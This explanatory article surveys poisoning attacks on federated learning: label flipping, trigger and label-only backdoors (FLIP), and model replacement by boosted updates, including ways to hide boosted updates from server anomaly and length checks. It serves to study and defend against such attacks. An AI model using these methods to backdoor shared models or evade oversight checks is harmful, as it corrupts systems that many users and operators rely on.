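# Label flipping and direct update poisoning by malicious clients in federated learning

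## What can a malicious client in federated learning control?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, banks or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, which is the resulting change in the model. The server combines the updates into a shared model and sends that back to clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for phones, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but often too private to collect. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the Chinese bank WeBank among the users of federated learning.

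An attacker who owns or takes over some of the clients can corrupt the shared model in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's local data, for instance by flipping labels, and lets the prescribed training run. In update poisoning, which much of the literature calls model poisoning, the attacker computes or alters the update freely. Update poisoning is at least as powerful as data poisoning, but how much more powerful is harder to say and depends on the attacker's goal and on exactly what the client can control.

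### One training round

At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set of clients, $S_t$, and sends them the current model, a long vector of parameters $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually by stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and moves the parameters a short step the other way. The training protocol fixes the number of passes over the data (epochs), the batch size and the length of the step (the learning rate). The client ends up with a local model $w_t^k$ and sends the update $\Delta_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$. The server then takes a weighted average, which Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write in essentially this form:

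$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, \Delta_t^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the next shared model, the fraction is client $k$'s share of all the examples that the selected clients hold, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves along the average update. With $\eta = 1$, the new model is the weighted average of the local models. This is the FederatedAveraging algorithm (FedAvg) of McMahan and colleagues. Some researchers weight every client equally, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences.

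Suppose ten clients with datasets of equal size take part in a round, $\eta$ is 1, and one client is malicious. Its update moves the shared model by a tenth of the update's length, while the nine honest updates move it in other directions. The server picks a new set of clients for the next round, and honest training may undo the attacker's change.

The malicious fraction can mean a share of all clients or a share of those in one round. Sun and colleagues used 3,383 clients, each holding one writer's handwritten digits, and selected 30 per round. If 3.3% of all clients are malicious, an average round includes one of them. If 0.33% are, a malicious client is selected about once in ten rounds and makes up 3.3% of the participants in that round. How often a client takes part also depends on the type of federation. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field,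 notes that when the clients are hundreds of millions of phones, the server may select a given phone once or never, whereas in a federation of a few institutions most clients join every round.

### Four levels of control

A malicious client may have any of four levels of control, each of which includes everything above it in the list.

1. Labels only. The client can change the class it assigns to an example but not the example's features (the pixels, words or measurements), and it trains as prescribed. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, define label poisoning this way: any fraction of the labels may be wrong, but the client follows the protocol exactly.
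2. Labels and features. The client can fill its dataset with whatever it likes, and still trains as prescribed. Trigger poisoning belongs here: the attacker adds a chosen pattern to some images and relabels them with a target class.
3. The local training procedure. The client can also change the number of epochs, the learning rate or the loss function. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, describe an attacker who trains on poisoned data but periodically pulls the local model back to within a fixed distance of the shared one, so that the update never grows long enough to look suspicious.
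4. The submitted update. The client can send any vector of the right length. It may be random noise, an honest update with its signs reversed, or a backdoored update that the attacker has multiplied by some factor so that it survives averaging (boosting).

Control of the training procedure falls between changing the data and changing the update directly, and researchers classify it differently. Zhang and colleagues class it as a form of model poisoning. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), which introduced update poisoning under the name of model poisoning, lets its "data poisoning" baseline change the learning rate and the number of epochs. In its image experiments, attacker-controlled clients trained for six epochs at an initial learning rate of 0.05, while honest clients trained for two epochs at 0.1. The baseline therefore had more freedom than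 data poisoning strictly allows. If anything, the paper's well-known gap between boosted updates and this baseline understates the gap between boosted updates and a client that can only change its data.

The levels nest for a simple reason. A client that may submit anything can flip its labels, run the prescribed training and submit exactly what comes out. Write $U_{\text{labels}}$ for the set of updates that a labels-only client can produce from a given shared model, and likewise for the others, with $d$ the number of parameters:

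$$U_{\text{labels}} \subseteq U_{\text{data}} \subseteq U_{\text{training}} \subseteq \mathbb{R}^d$$

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, describe similar nested sets for single gradients. The largest set contains every vector, the next contains only the gradients that some dataset could produce, and the smallest contains only those that relabelling existing examples could produce.

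An update poisoner can do at least as well as a data poisoner who has the same clients and the same knowledge, but how much better is an open question. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectured in 2019 that update poisoning is provably stronger, reported no formal statement of this, and proposed measuring the gap as a research problem. In practice, a data poisoner may control more clients, since mislabelling data on a phone takes much less access than breaking into its software.

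What an attacker knows is separate from what it controls. The server sends its model to every selected client, so an attacker inside the training software can read the parameters. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a data poisoner cannot read them, because the copy being trained on a phone is separate from the copy the user interacts with. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi instead assume a data poisoner who can only flip labels but reads the model and the gradients at every step, and uses them to compute the most damaging flips available each time.

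### Why would a client flip only labels?

A federated client normally holds both the features and the labels of its examples, so whoever can edit the labels of the photos on a phone can usually edit the photos too. In text, labels and features are nearly the same data. McMahan and colleagues note that typed text is self-labeled, because for a next-word predictor each word is the correct answer for the words before it. Each word is also part of the input for the words after it, so changing a label changes features as well.

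Many experiments therefore use label flipping by choice. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues chose it in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) because it takes little time and energy, requires no knowledge of the model or of other clients' data, and doesn't change the client's software, so a non-expert could do it.

In other settings, attackers can change only the labels because they can't control the features. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe workers who label images that someone else has selected. Peng and colleagues describe users of a secure email system who mark spam as legitimate while the system trains its spam filter. The senders determine the features, and the user supplies only a one-bit label. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes the opposite limit in systems that certify labels, where an attacker has to leave the labels correct and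 alter the features imperceptibly (clean-label poisoning).

Researchers also use "label flipping" for attacks that differ a good deal:

- Tolpegin and colleagues relabel one source class as one target class, for example every airplane as a bird. *AntiFLipper* (2025) and *GShield* (2025), two proposed defences, use the same attack.
- Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a mirrored version: with ten classes numbered 0 to 9, label $y$ becomes $9 - y$, so every example gets a wrong label. They treat it as an attack on general accuracy. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) uses the mirrored mapping too, but classifies it as a targeted attack.
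- *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) shifts every label up by one, with 9 wrapping round to 0, in order to degrade the model generally.
- *PoiCGAN* (2026) uses the term for the whole family of data poisoning that alters labels, as opposed to clean-label attacks. On that usage trigger poisoning is label flipping. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) instead lists label flipping and backdoor attacks as separate techniques.

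A finding that label flipping works or fails therefore means little without knowing which labels the attacker changed and what counted as success. Below, "label flipping" means any change to the labels that leaves the features unchanged, which excludes trigger poisoning.

### Goals and their measures

A backdoor makes the shared model behave as the attacker chooses on selected inputs and normally on all others. The selected inputs may carry an added trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues put a pixel pattern on images and trained the model to classify any image with that pattern as a bird. A backdoor can also work without a trigger. In the same paper, the attacker teaches the model that green cars are birds, so an unmodified photograph of a green car activates the backdoor. Sun and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes the model read certain people's handwritten 7s as 1s.

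The attack success rate measures how well a backdoor works. It is the share of backdoor inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. In the green-car experiment, the attacker trained on 27 pictures of green cars, and the test set consisted of 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three other green-car pictures. The attack success rate needs to be reported with accuracy on ordinary test data, because a model that labels every image as a bird, the target class, would also score 100%.

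Confusing one class with another is a broader aim. The attacker wants airplanes in general to come out as birds, with no special airplane and no trigger. Researchers measure this by source-class recall, the share of true members of the attacked class that the model still recognises:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

$TP$ counts the airplanes that the model labels as airplanes, and $FN$ counts those it labels as something else. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. In a 2020 study using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Tolpegin and colleagues spread the data evenly over the clients and had a malicious 40% of them relabel dogs as cats. Recall for dogs fell to zero, but overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, because only one test image in ten is a dog.

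An untargeted attack aims to lower a model's overall accuracy, so the drop in accuracy (or rise in error rate) on ordinary test data measures its success. Shejwalkar and colleagues imagine a company that sabotages a competitor's model so that it reaches between 78% and 82% accuracy instead of 85%. The competitor might never notice, because it would have no way to know that 85% was possible.

These goals are easy to confuse because papers use the same terms for different ones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while *GShield* uses "targeted" for class confusion. Zhang and colleagues report an attack success rate for label flipping, but in the version they test, which moves labels to a chosen class, this rate measures class confusion rather than a backdoor.

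A worse problem for comparing the two routes is that most work on update poisoning is untargeted and most work on data poisoning is targeted, as Zhang and colleagues observe, although either route can in principle serve any goal. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), an influential study of update poisoning, explicitly covers only untargeted attacks. Setting its results against those of a backdoor planted through poisoned data would compare two goals as much as two kinds of access.

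### Heterogeneity and data the server cannot see

Honest clients do not send identical updates. People photograph different things, write their 7s differently and type in different dialects, and some use their phones far more than others. Heterogeneity is the degree to which honest clients' data, and so their updates, differ from one another. Peng and colleagues define it through gradients, as a bound $\xi$ such that at every model $w$

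$$\max_{k\ \text{honest}} \lVert \nabla f_k(w) - \nabla f(w) \rVert \le \xi$$

where $f_k$ is the average loss on client $k$'s data and $f$ is the mean of these losses over the honest clients. A large $\xi$ allows some honest client to pull a long way from the honest average. Experimenters often create heterogeneity artificially, by drawing each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter $\alpha$; the smaller $\alpha$ is, the more lopsided the mixes. Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.5, Bagdasaryan and colleagues to 0.9.

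Heterogeneity in clients' data helps an attacker hide, since an unusual update may come from an honest client with unusual data. Wang and colleagues found that attempts to filter out backdoor attackers also removed honest clients whose data were merely diverse. Heterogeneity also affects how long a backdoor lasts, because honest clients that hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked inputs can train the model back towards the right answer. Sun and colleagues let honest clients keep such examples of the attacked digits, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues arranged their image data so that only the attacker held green cars.

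Federated learning is designed to keep raw data on the clients, so the server cannot see that a client has labelled an image of a dog "cat". It could inspect the updates instead, and many defences do. For example, robust aggregation rules replace the plain average with one that limits the influence of outlying updates. But some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. The server then cannot tell which client sent a strange update, or whether any single client did.

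A server might try to verify the training instead of the data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests that a phone's hardware could attest that the phone computed an update correctly from pictures taken with its own camera. If this worked, a malicious client would lose control of the update, the training procedure and most of the features, but the phone's owner could still give the pictures the wrong labels.

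## How does a flipped label put a backdoor into the shared model?

A client that can only mislabel its data affects the shared model through gradients. Each wrong label changes the gradient of one example, local training turns the client's gradients into an update, and the server averages that update with the others. These steps can be worked out by hand for softmax regression, a simple classifier for several classes. The last layer of most neural-network classifiers is a softmax regression, so much of the result also applies to them.

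### The gradient of a mislabelled example

Softmax regression keeps one row of weights $W_j$ for each class $j$. For an input $x$ it computes a score $z_j = W_j \cdot x$ per class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_j = e^{z_j} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Let $y_j$ be 1 for the class on the example's label and 0 for every other class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class:

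$$\ell = -\sum_j y_j \log p_j = \log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \sum_j y_j z_j$$

The derivative with respect to $z_j$ is $p_j - y_j$. Since $z_j$ is the product of $W_j$ and $x$, the gradient for row $j$ is

$$\nabla_{W_j} \ell = (p_j - y_j)\,x$$

When a client changes an example's label from class $a$ to class $b$, the features $x$ and the predicted probabilities stay the same. Only $y_a$ drops from 1 to 0 and $y_b$ rises from 0 to 1. The flip therefore adds $x$ to the gradient of the old class's row, subtracts $x$ from the gradient of the new class's row and leaves the other rows unchanged. The total shift has length $\sqrt{\lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert x \rVert^2} = \sqrt{2}\,\lVert x \rVert$, whatever the model currently predicts, so an attacker who cannot change $x$ cannot make the shift longer. Peng and colleagues base their analysis of label poisoning on a similar bound.

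Suppose a model gives the input $x = (1, 2)$ probability 0.7 of being a car, 0.2 of being a bird and 0.1 of being something else. The true label is "car", and the client changes it to "bird".

| Row | Gradient with label "car" | Gradient with label "bird" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (−0.3, −0.6) | (0.7, 1.4) | (1, 2) |
| Bird | (0.2, 0.4) | (−0.8, −1.6) | (−1, −2) |
| Other | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0) |

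The shift has length $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.16. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so one step on the mislabelled example at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the probability of "car" for this input from 0.70 to 0.56 and raises "bird" from 0.20 to 0.34. The mislabelled example also changes the weights more than a correctly labelled one would, because its gradient has length 2.39 instead of 0.84. The gap grows as the model improves. Once the model is nearly certain that $x$ is a car, the gradient's length is close to zero with the correct label and close to $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert x \rVert$ with the wrong one.

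The same step changes the scores of any other input $x'$ in proportion to $x \cdot x'$. Training on one green car relabelled as a bird therefore raises the bird score slightly for every car, and more for other green cars.

In a deep network, $x$ in the formula becomes the vector of features that the earlier layers compute, and the error $p_j - y_j$ also travels back and changes those layers. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) derives the same error term and concludes that, as training proceeds, honest and malicious clients come to agree on every class except the two whose labels the attacker mixed up. The gradients of those two output neurons therefore stay large and point in conflicting directions. Tolpegin and colleagues had earlier projected the updates to the attacked class's output weights onto two dimensions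 and found that malicious clients formed a visibly separate cluster, even when they made up only 2% of all clients.

### Dilution by honest clients

If each selected client takes a single gradient step, the weighted average of their updates equals the step the server would have taken on all their examples pooled together. A flipped label on one client therefore has the same effect as one flipped label in the pooled data. With ten clients of 100 examples each, the flip worked out above shifts the average gradient by 3.16/1,000, or about 0.003. If clients take many steps between averages, the equivalence is only approximate, because each step after the first starts from a local model that earlier steps have already changed.

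Honest clients push the model back toward the correct label, "car". Suppose the pooled data contains many copies of $x$, with a share $q$ labelled "bird" and the rest labelled "car". The average gradient for the bird row is $(p_{\text{bird}} - q)\,x$, which is zero when $p_{\text{bird}} = q$. Training on these examples alone therefore settles when the model gives "bird" a probability of $q$, and the model predicts "bird" only if $q$ exceeds one half. The attack's success depends on the share of inputs like $x$ that are poisoned, which can differ greatly from the fraction of clients that are malicious.

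In an October 2026 experiment, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, took a network that already recognised ten classes of sketches with 97.5% accuracy and froze everything but its last layer. Ten clients with heterogeneous data then trained that layer for 50 rounds under plain weighted averaging, with every client taking part in every round. The training was therefore softmax regression on fixed features. In one set of runs, the malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. In another, they stamped a 32-pixel white pattern on a fifth of their training images, none of them donuts, and relabelled those images as donuts.

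| Malicious clients | Share of all circles relabelled | Circles classified as donuts | Share of all images with trigger | Triggered images classified as donuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 21.9% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 10.0% | 31.3% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 20.0% | 54.7% |

Label flipping did some damage in the run with three malicious clients because they held most of the circles, but it had no effect in the run with five because they held few. The success of the attack using triggered images grew steadily with the amount of poisoned data, because no honest client had images with the pattern and so no honest data directly countered the attack. These are single runs, and both attacks were still becoming more effective at round 50 in the runs with three malicious clients.

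The one-half mark does not carry over to whole networks. In *AntiFLipper*, 40% of all clients tried to lower accuracy by swapping the labels of all ten classes in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on), and every client took part in every round. Under plain averaging with evenly distributed data, the mean accuracy over training was 52% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97% and 70% under the paper's own defence. By the pooled-data argument, a 60% honest majority should have kept most predictions right. One possible reason it did not is that clients trained the full network for three epochs between averages, which gave each malicious client time to fit its wrong labels and change the features as well.

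A client can also raise $q$ by counting its poisoned examples several times. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, work this out for image generators that take a class label and produce a picture of that class. If a fraction $\alpha$ of all clients is malicious, each flips a share $p$ of its source-class images and weights them by a factor $r$, and the source and target classes make up shares $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ of the data, then the poisoned share of the target class is

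$$\beta = \frac{\alpha p r\, \Pi_s}{\Pi_t + \alpha p r\, \Pi_s}$$

If classes are equal in size and 10% of clients are malicious, flipping everything gives them a share of 9%. Weighting the flipped images five times as heavily raises it to 33%. (Reweighting the loss requires control of the training procedure, although a client could get much the same effect by duplicating the images.) The attack aimed to confuse classes, for instance by making a generator draw 3s when asked for 2s. In the experiments, which used 50 clients, a share of 9% left the generated images no closer to the source class than before, while 33% moved them somewhat closer. Shah and Ghosh also argue that such attacks are hard to notice, because the generated class should drift from the true one only with the square of $\beta$. Their measurements fit this badly, since the estimated divergence from the true class on handwritten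 characters jumped from 0.4 to 40 at the smallest dose.

### Class confusion and the timing of the attack

The 2020 study by Tolpegin and colleagues is still the standard one on source-to-target flipping. They used CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and split each dataset evenly over 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server selected five clients and took the plain average of their updates. The table shows how many percentage points source-class recall fell, averaged over ten runs, for each fraction of clients that were malicious.

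| Flip | 2% | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat (CIFAR-10) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Trouser to dress (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Shirt to T-shirt (Fashion-MNIST) | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |

The drop in recall for dogs levels off at 69.2 points because the unpoisoned model recognised only 69.2% of them. With 10% malicious clients, the flip barely affected the eight classes not involved in it, whose recall changed by at most 0.34 points in total. An attacker can't easily tell in advance which pair of classes will work best. The unpoisoned model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, yet the airplane flip often did more harm.

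The attack's effect depended heavily on when the malicious clients took part. When they took part only in the first 75 rounds, recall dropped and then recovered, and the final model was about as good as one trained without poisoning, though a few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds to recover. When they took part only from round 75 on, recall changed from round to round with the number of malicious clients the server drew. Drawing three or four more than in the previous round could cut recall by 40 to 60 points, and a similar decrease restored it. Much of the final result therefore depended on which clients were in the last round. If that round included a malicious client, final recall for the attacked class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST.

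The small rounds exaggerate these swings. One malicious client among five contributes a fifth of the average, and when 10% of the 50 clients are malicious, about 58% of rounds include none of them. The same malicious fraction would have a steadier and weaker effect if the server averaged hundreds of clients. An attacker can partly counter this by being online when others are not. When Tolpegin and colleagues made malicious clients more likely to be available late in training, recall fell by more than 20 points if at least 10% of clients were malicious.

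A model that classifies dogs as cats makes large errors on every honest client's dogs, and these errors produce large gradients. As soon as the attacker is absent, honest training therefore pulls the output rows for the two classes back.

None of this is a trigger backdoor, because any dog may be classified as a cat and the attacker cannot choose which inputs cause the error. Ordinary test data that include dogs also expose the damage. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's runs with ten malicious clients, flipping the labels of all circles lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by 9.7 points, almost exactly the drop expected from losing a class that makes up a tenth of those images. The trigger backdoor lowered it by only 0.8 points, though it worked on more than half of the images that carried the trigger.

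### Backdoors planted through the data

To create a backdoor by flipping labels, the attacker has to relabel inputs that share a feature the honest clients' inputs lack. For example, suppose a car is represented by two features, so that an ordinary car is $(1, 0)$ and a green car is $(1, 1)$. Honest clients with ordinary cars produce gradients of the form $(p_j - y_j)(1, 0)$, which never change the weight on the second feature. A client that labels green cars "bird" changes both weights. Honest examples undo the change to the first weight, but the change to the second builds up from round to round if no other client has inputs with that feature. The model learns to classify green cars as birds while still classifying ordinary cars as cars.

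Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested backdoors of this kind, which they call semantic, with green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of striped walls. Each training batch of 64 images contained 20 backdoor images and 44 correctly labeled ones, so that the client's model would learn to misclassify only the backdoor images. They also added slight noise to the backdoor images, so the attack was not strictly label flipping. When one malicious client among 100 was selected once, in a round of ten clients, averaging cancelled most of its contribution and the backdoor never appeared. Data poisoning did work when malicious clients participated repeatedly, but the attacker needed about 20% of all clients to reach the backdoor accuracy that model replacement, a form of update poisoning, achieved with far fewer.

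They also found that backdoors tied to green cars faded faster than those tied to striped walls, and that in a next-word predictor, backdoors tied to common sentences faded faster than those tied to unusual ones. They attribute this to honest clients overwriting the backdoors by training on data that resembles green cars and common sentences. They observed this fading after boosted updates, but the honest gradients that erase a backdoor depend only on the current model, not on how the backdoor got there.

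In trigger poisoning, the attacker supplies the missing feature by adding a pattern that no honest image contains. Any image can then carry the backdoor, but the attacker needs access to the features both in training and in use. Results with plain averaging vary widely. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that pixel-pattern poisoning failed completely, since the model classified 10% of patterned images as birds, no more than the share of birds in the data. Perifanis and Pavlidis reported a 22% success rate with three of ten clients malicious and active in every round. How often the attacker takes part probably explains some of the difference.

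Honest clients never see the trigger, but their training still changes the weights that respond to it, so these backdoors fade too. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), malicious clients left after round 400. Ordinary trigger poisoning then gradually became less successful, while a backdoor with a trigger optimised during training held for more than 1,000 rounds. *SPA* (2025) reports an attack success rate above 90% for more than 900 rounds after a 100-round attack by three malicious clients, with no defence in place. Its attack goes well beyond stamping and relabelling images, because it aligns the model's internal features for the backdoor with features the model already uses. Forgetting looked like a fairly reliable limit on backdoors in 2018, but it now depends on how much work the attacker puts into them.

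### A trigger planted with labels alone

An attacker can also make a model respond to a trigger that appears in no training image. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes a three-step method called FLIP that does this by changing only the labels.

1. The attacker trains "expert" models on conventionally poisoned data, with triggered and relabelled images, and saves their parameters along the way.
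2. The attacker then searches for labels that make clean images imitate that training. From a saved expert model $\theta_k$, one gradient step on the poisoned batch leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. A second step from the same point, on the clean versions of the images with adjustable "soft" labels (probabilities over the classes), leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce
$$\frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}$$
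3. The attacker picks the $m$ images whose soft labels most strongly favour a wrong class and gives each of them that class as its ordinary label.

This may work because, under the softmax gradient, each flip to the target class adds the image's feature vector, times the learning rate, to the target class's row of weights. If the flipped images' feature vectors add up to roughly what the trigger produces, the target class's score rises when the trigger appears. Comparing raw pixels is a poor way to find these images. When Jha and colleagues flipped the images that most resembled the trigger, they needed about ten times as many flips, no better than flipping random images of the source class.

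Their main test used CIFAR-10, with trucks to be classified as deer. The attack success rate depended on the number of flips among 50,000 training labels and on the trigger:

| Trigger | 150 flips | 300 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint wave pattern over the whole image | 12.4% | 54.9% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Small patches in all four corners | 28.4% | 95.3% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
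| Three altered pixels | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |

With the wave pattern, flipping 1,000 labels (2% of the total) lowered ordinary accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.7%. The backdoor was harder to plant in other settings. With 1,500 flips, it succeeded 95% of the time on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 57% of the time on the larger Tiny-ImageNet.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reproduced the wave-pattern result, with 99.7% success at 1,500 flips, but got only 32.4% instead of 99.9% for the corner patches. Their trigger changed nine pixels in one corner, whereas Jha and colleagues describe patches in all four, which may account for much of the gap. Dey and Islam also found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on trucks and 1,209 gave the label "deer", so the attack looks much like source-to-target flipping with carefully chosen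 examples.

Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on a single user training one model on the whole dataset, with labels from crowd workers or another model, and not on federated clients. A federation would make the attack harder in at least two ways. FLIP chooses which labels to flip from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but if 100 clients shared those images equally, each would hold only about ten of the 1,000 best candidates. A malicious client could search its own 500 images for the best flips, but it would have much less choice. Jha and colleagues found that partial knowledge of the training data weakened FLIP more than a wrong guess about the model did. FLIP also imitates one continuous training run, and averaging with honest clients would interrupt that run every round.

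Federated learning would also prevent the server from filtering out suspicious labels as Dey and Islam do, because the server has neither the images nor the labels. Their filter compares the labels with the features that a public image model computes from the training images. On the truck-to-deer attack, it removed the backdoor after deleting 6% of the data, but about a quarter of the attack survived on three harder pairs of classes.

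## What more can a client do by writing the update itself?

When a client trains on poisoned data, averaging dilutes its update. A client that controls the update itself can offset this by scaling the update up before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this in 2018 to replace the shared model with a backdoored one in a single round, an attack they call model replacement.

### Replacing the shared model

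They write plain averaging in a slightly different form from the formula given earlier:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{k \in S_t} \Delta_t^k$$

Here $n$ is the number of clients in the whole federation, $m$ is the number in the round, and every client has equal weight. Because the formula divides by $n$, the new model is the average of the local models when $\eta = n/m$, rather than when $\eta = 1$.

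The attacker starts from $w_t$ and trains a model $X$ that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor. It then needs an update that makes $w_{t+1}$ equal to $X$. Solving the averaging formula for the attacker's own term gives

$$\Delta^{\text{mal}} = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_t^k$$

This is exact, but the attacker can't compute it without knowing the honest updates. It therefore drops the sum and submits $\frac{n}{\eta}(X - w_t)$, which is its ordinary update boosted by $n/\eta$. Putting that back into the averaging formula shows what the omission costs:

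$$w_{t+1} = X + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_t^k$$

The new model misses $X$ by exactly the step that the honest clients' updates add in that round.

For example, suppose the server takes the plain average of ten clients' updates, and one parameter of the shared model is 2. The attacker wants to raise the parameter to 3, so it submits a change of 10 instead of 1. If the nine honest changes add up to 0.5, the parameter becomes 2 + 10.5/10 = 3.05. Without boosting, it would have become 2.15. But if each honest client submits a change of 1, the boosted attack overshoots to 3.9.

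Dropping the sum is therefore safe only when the honest updates nearly cancel. This happens near convergence, when the clients' average gradient is close to zero. Clients with unusual data may still send large updates, but these point in different directions. Early in training, all the clients are learning the same things, such as frequent words or common shapes, so their updates add up. These large shared steps spoil the replacement, and in the following rounds they also overwrite the weights that hold the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues injected the same backdoor into a next-word predictor at various points in 10,000 rounds of training. Backdoors injected in the very early rounds quickly disappeared, while those injected after round 1,000 tended to last.

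The attacker also has to know $n/\eta$, but only roughly. A boosting factor $\gamma$ below $n/\eta$ moves the shared model only part of the way from $w_t$ to $X$, which may be enough. In the word-prediction task, where $n/\eta$ was 100, a factor of 100 gave 100% backdoor accuracy (the paper's term for attack success rate), and considerably smaller factors still gave high accuracy. Factors above 100 did not break the model's normal predictions. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it a little each time and test the resulting shared model for the backdoor.

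Finally, the derivation assumes that the server gives each client a fixed weight and accepts updates of any length. If the server weights clients by the number of examples they report, a malicious client can gain influence by exaggerating that number. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, weights all clients equally for this reason. A limit on the length of updates is a more serious obstacle for the attacker.

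### Hiding the boost

An update a hundred times longer than normal is easy to spot if the server can see individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe two ways round this. In the first, the attacker adds a penalty for looking unusual to the loss it trains on:

$$\ell = \alpha\, \ell_{\text{class}} + (1 - \alpha)\, \ell_{\text{ano}}$$

The term $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss on the mixture of correct and backdoor examples. The term $\ell_{\text{ano}}$ grows as the local model moves away from what the server treats as normal, for instance in its distance from the shared model or in its direction. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the attack less noticeable but somewhat weakens the backdoor. The attacker has to know or guess what the server checks.

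If the server checks only the length of each update, the attacker can train without a penalty and then boost its update up to the limit. With a limit $S$, the factor is $\gamma = S / \lVert X - w_t \rVert$. The attacker can no longer replace the model in one step, because its update can move the shared model no further than an honest update of the maximum length. It needs either more clients or a backdoor that requires only a small change.

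When an attacker controlled five of the 100 clients in a word-prediction round and split a boosted update among them, each part had an ordinary length and the backdoor accuracy still reached 50%. The size of the required update depends on the words. With a boosting factor of 80, making the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" took an update of length 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" cut this to 26.7, while keeping "is" and changing the target to the rare word "palatable" raised it to 89.5. A backdoor therefore needs the smallest update when its trigger is rare and its target word is common.

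A length limit weakens single-round attacks most. In one test by Dao and colleagues, the attacker controlled a tenth of the clients, and all of them submitted boosted updates in a single round to plant a fixed pixel pattern as a trigger. The average attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.4% under plain averaging and 0.0% when the server shortened overlong updates. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, describe such limits as widely adopted in industrial systems, so pure model replacement mainly shows what a client can do to an unprotected server.

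### The 2018 comparison with data poisoning

Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured that difference on two tasks, with no defence on the server.

| | Image classification | Next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 | One month of Reddit posts |
| Clients in total | 100 | 83,293 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 100 |
| Model | ResNet18, 2.7 million parameters | Two-layer LSTM, 10 million parameters |
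| Honest training | 2 epochs, learning rate 0.1 | 2 epochs, learning rate 20 |
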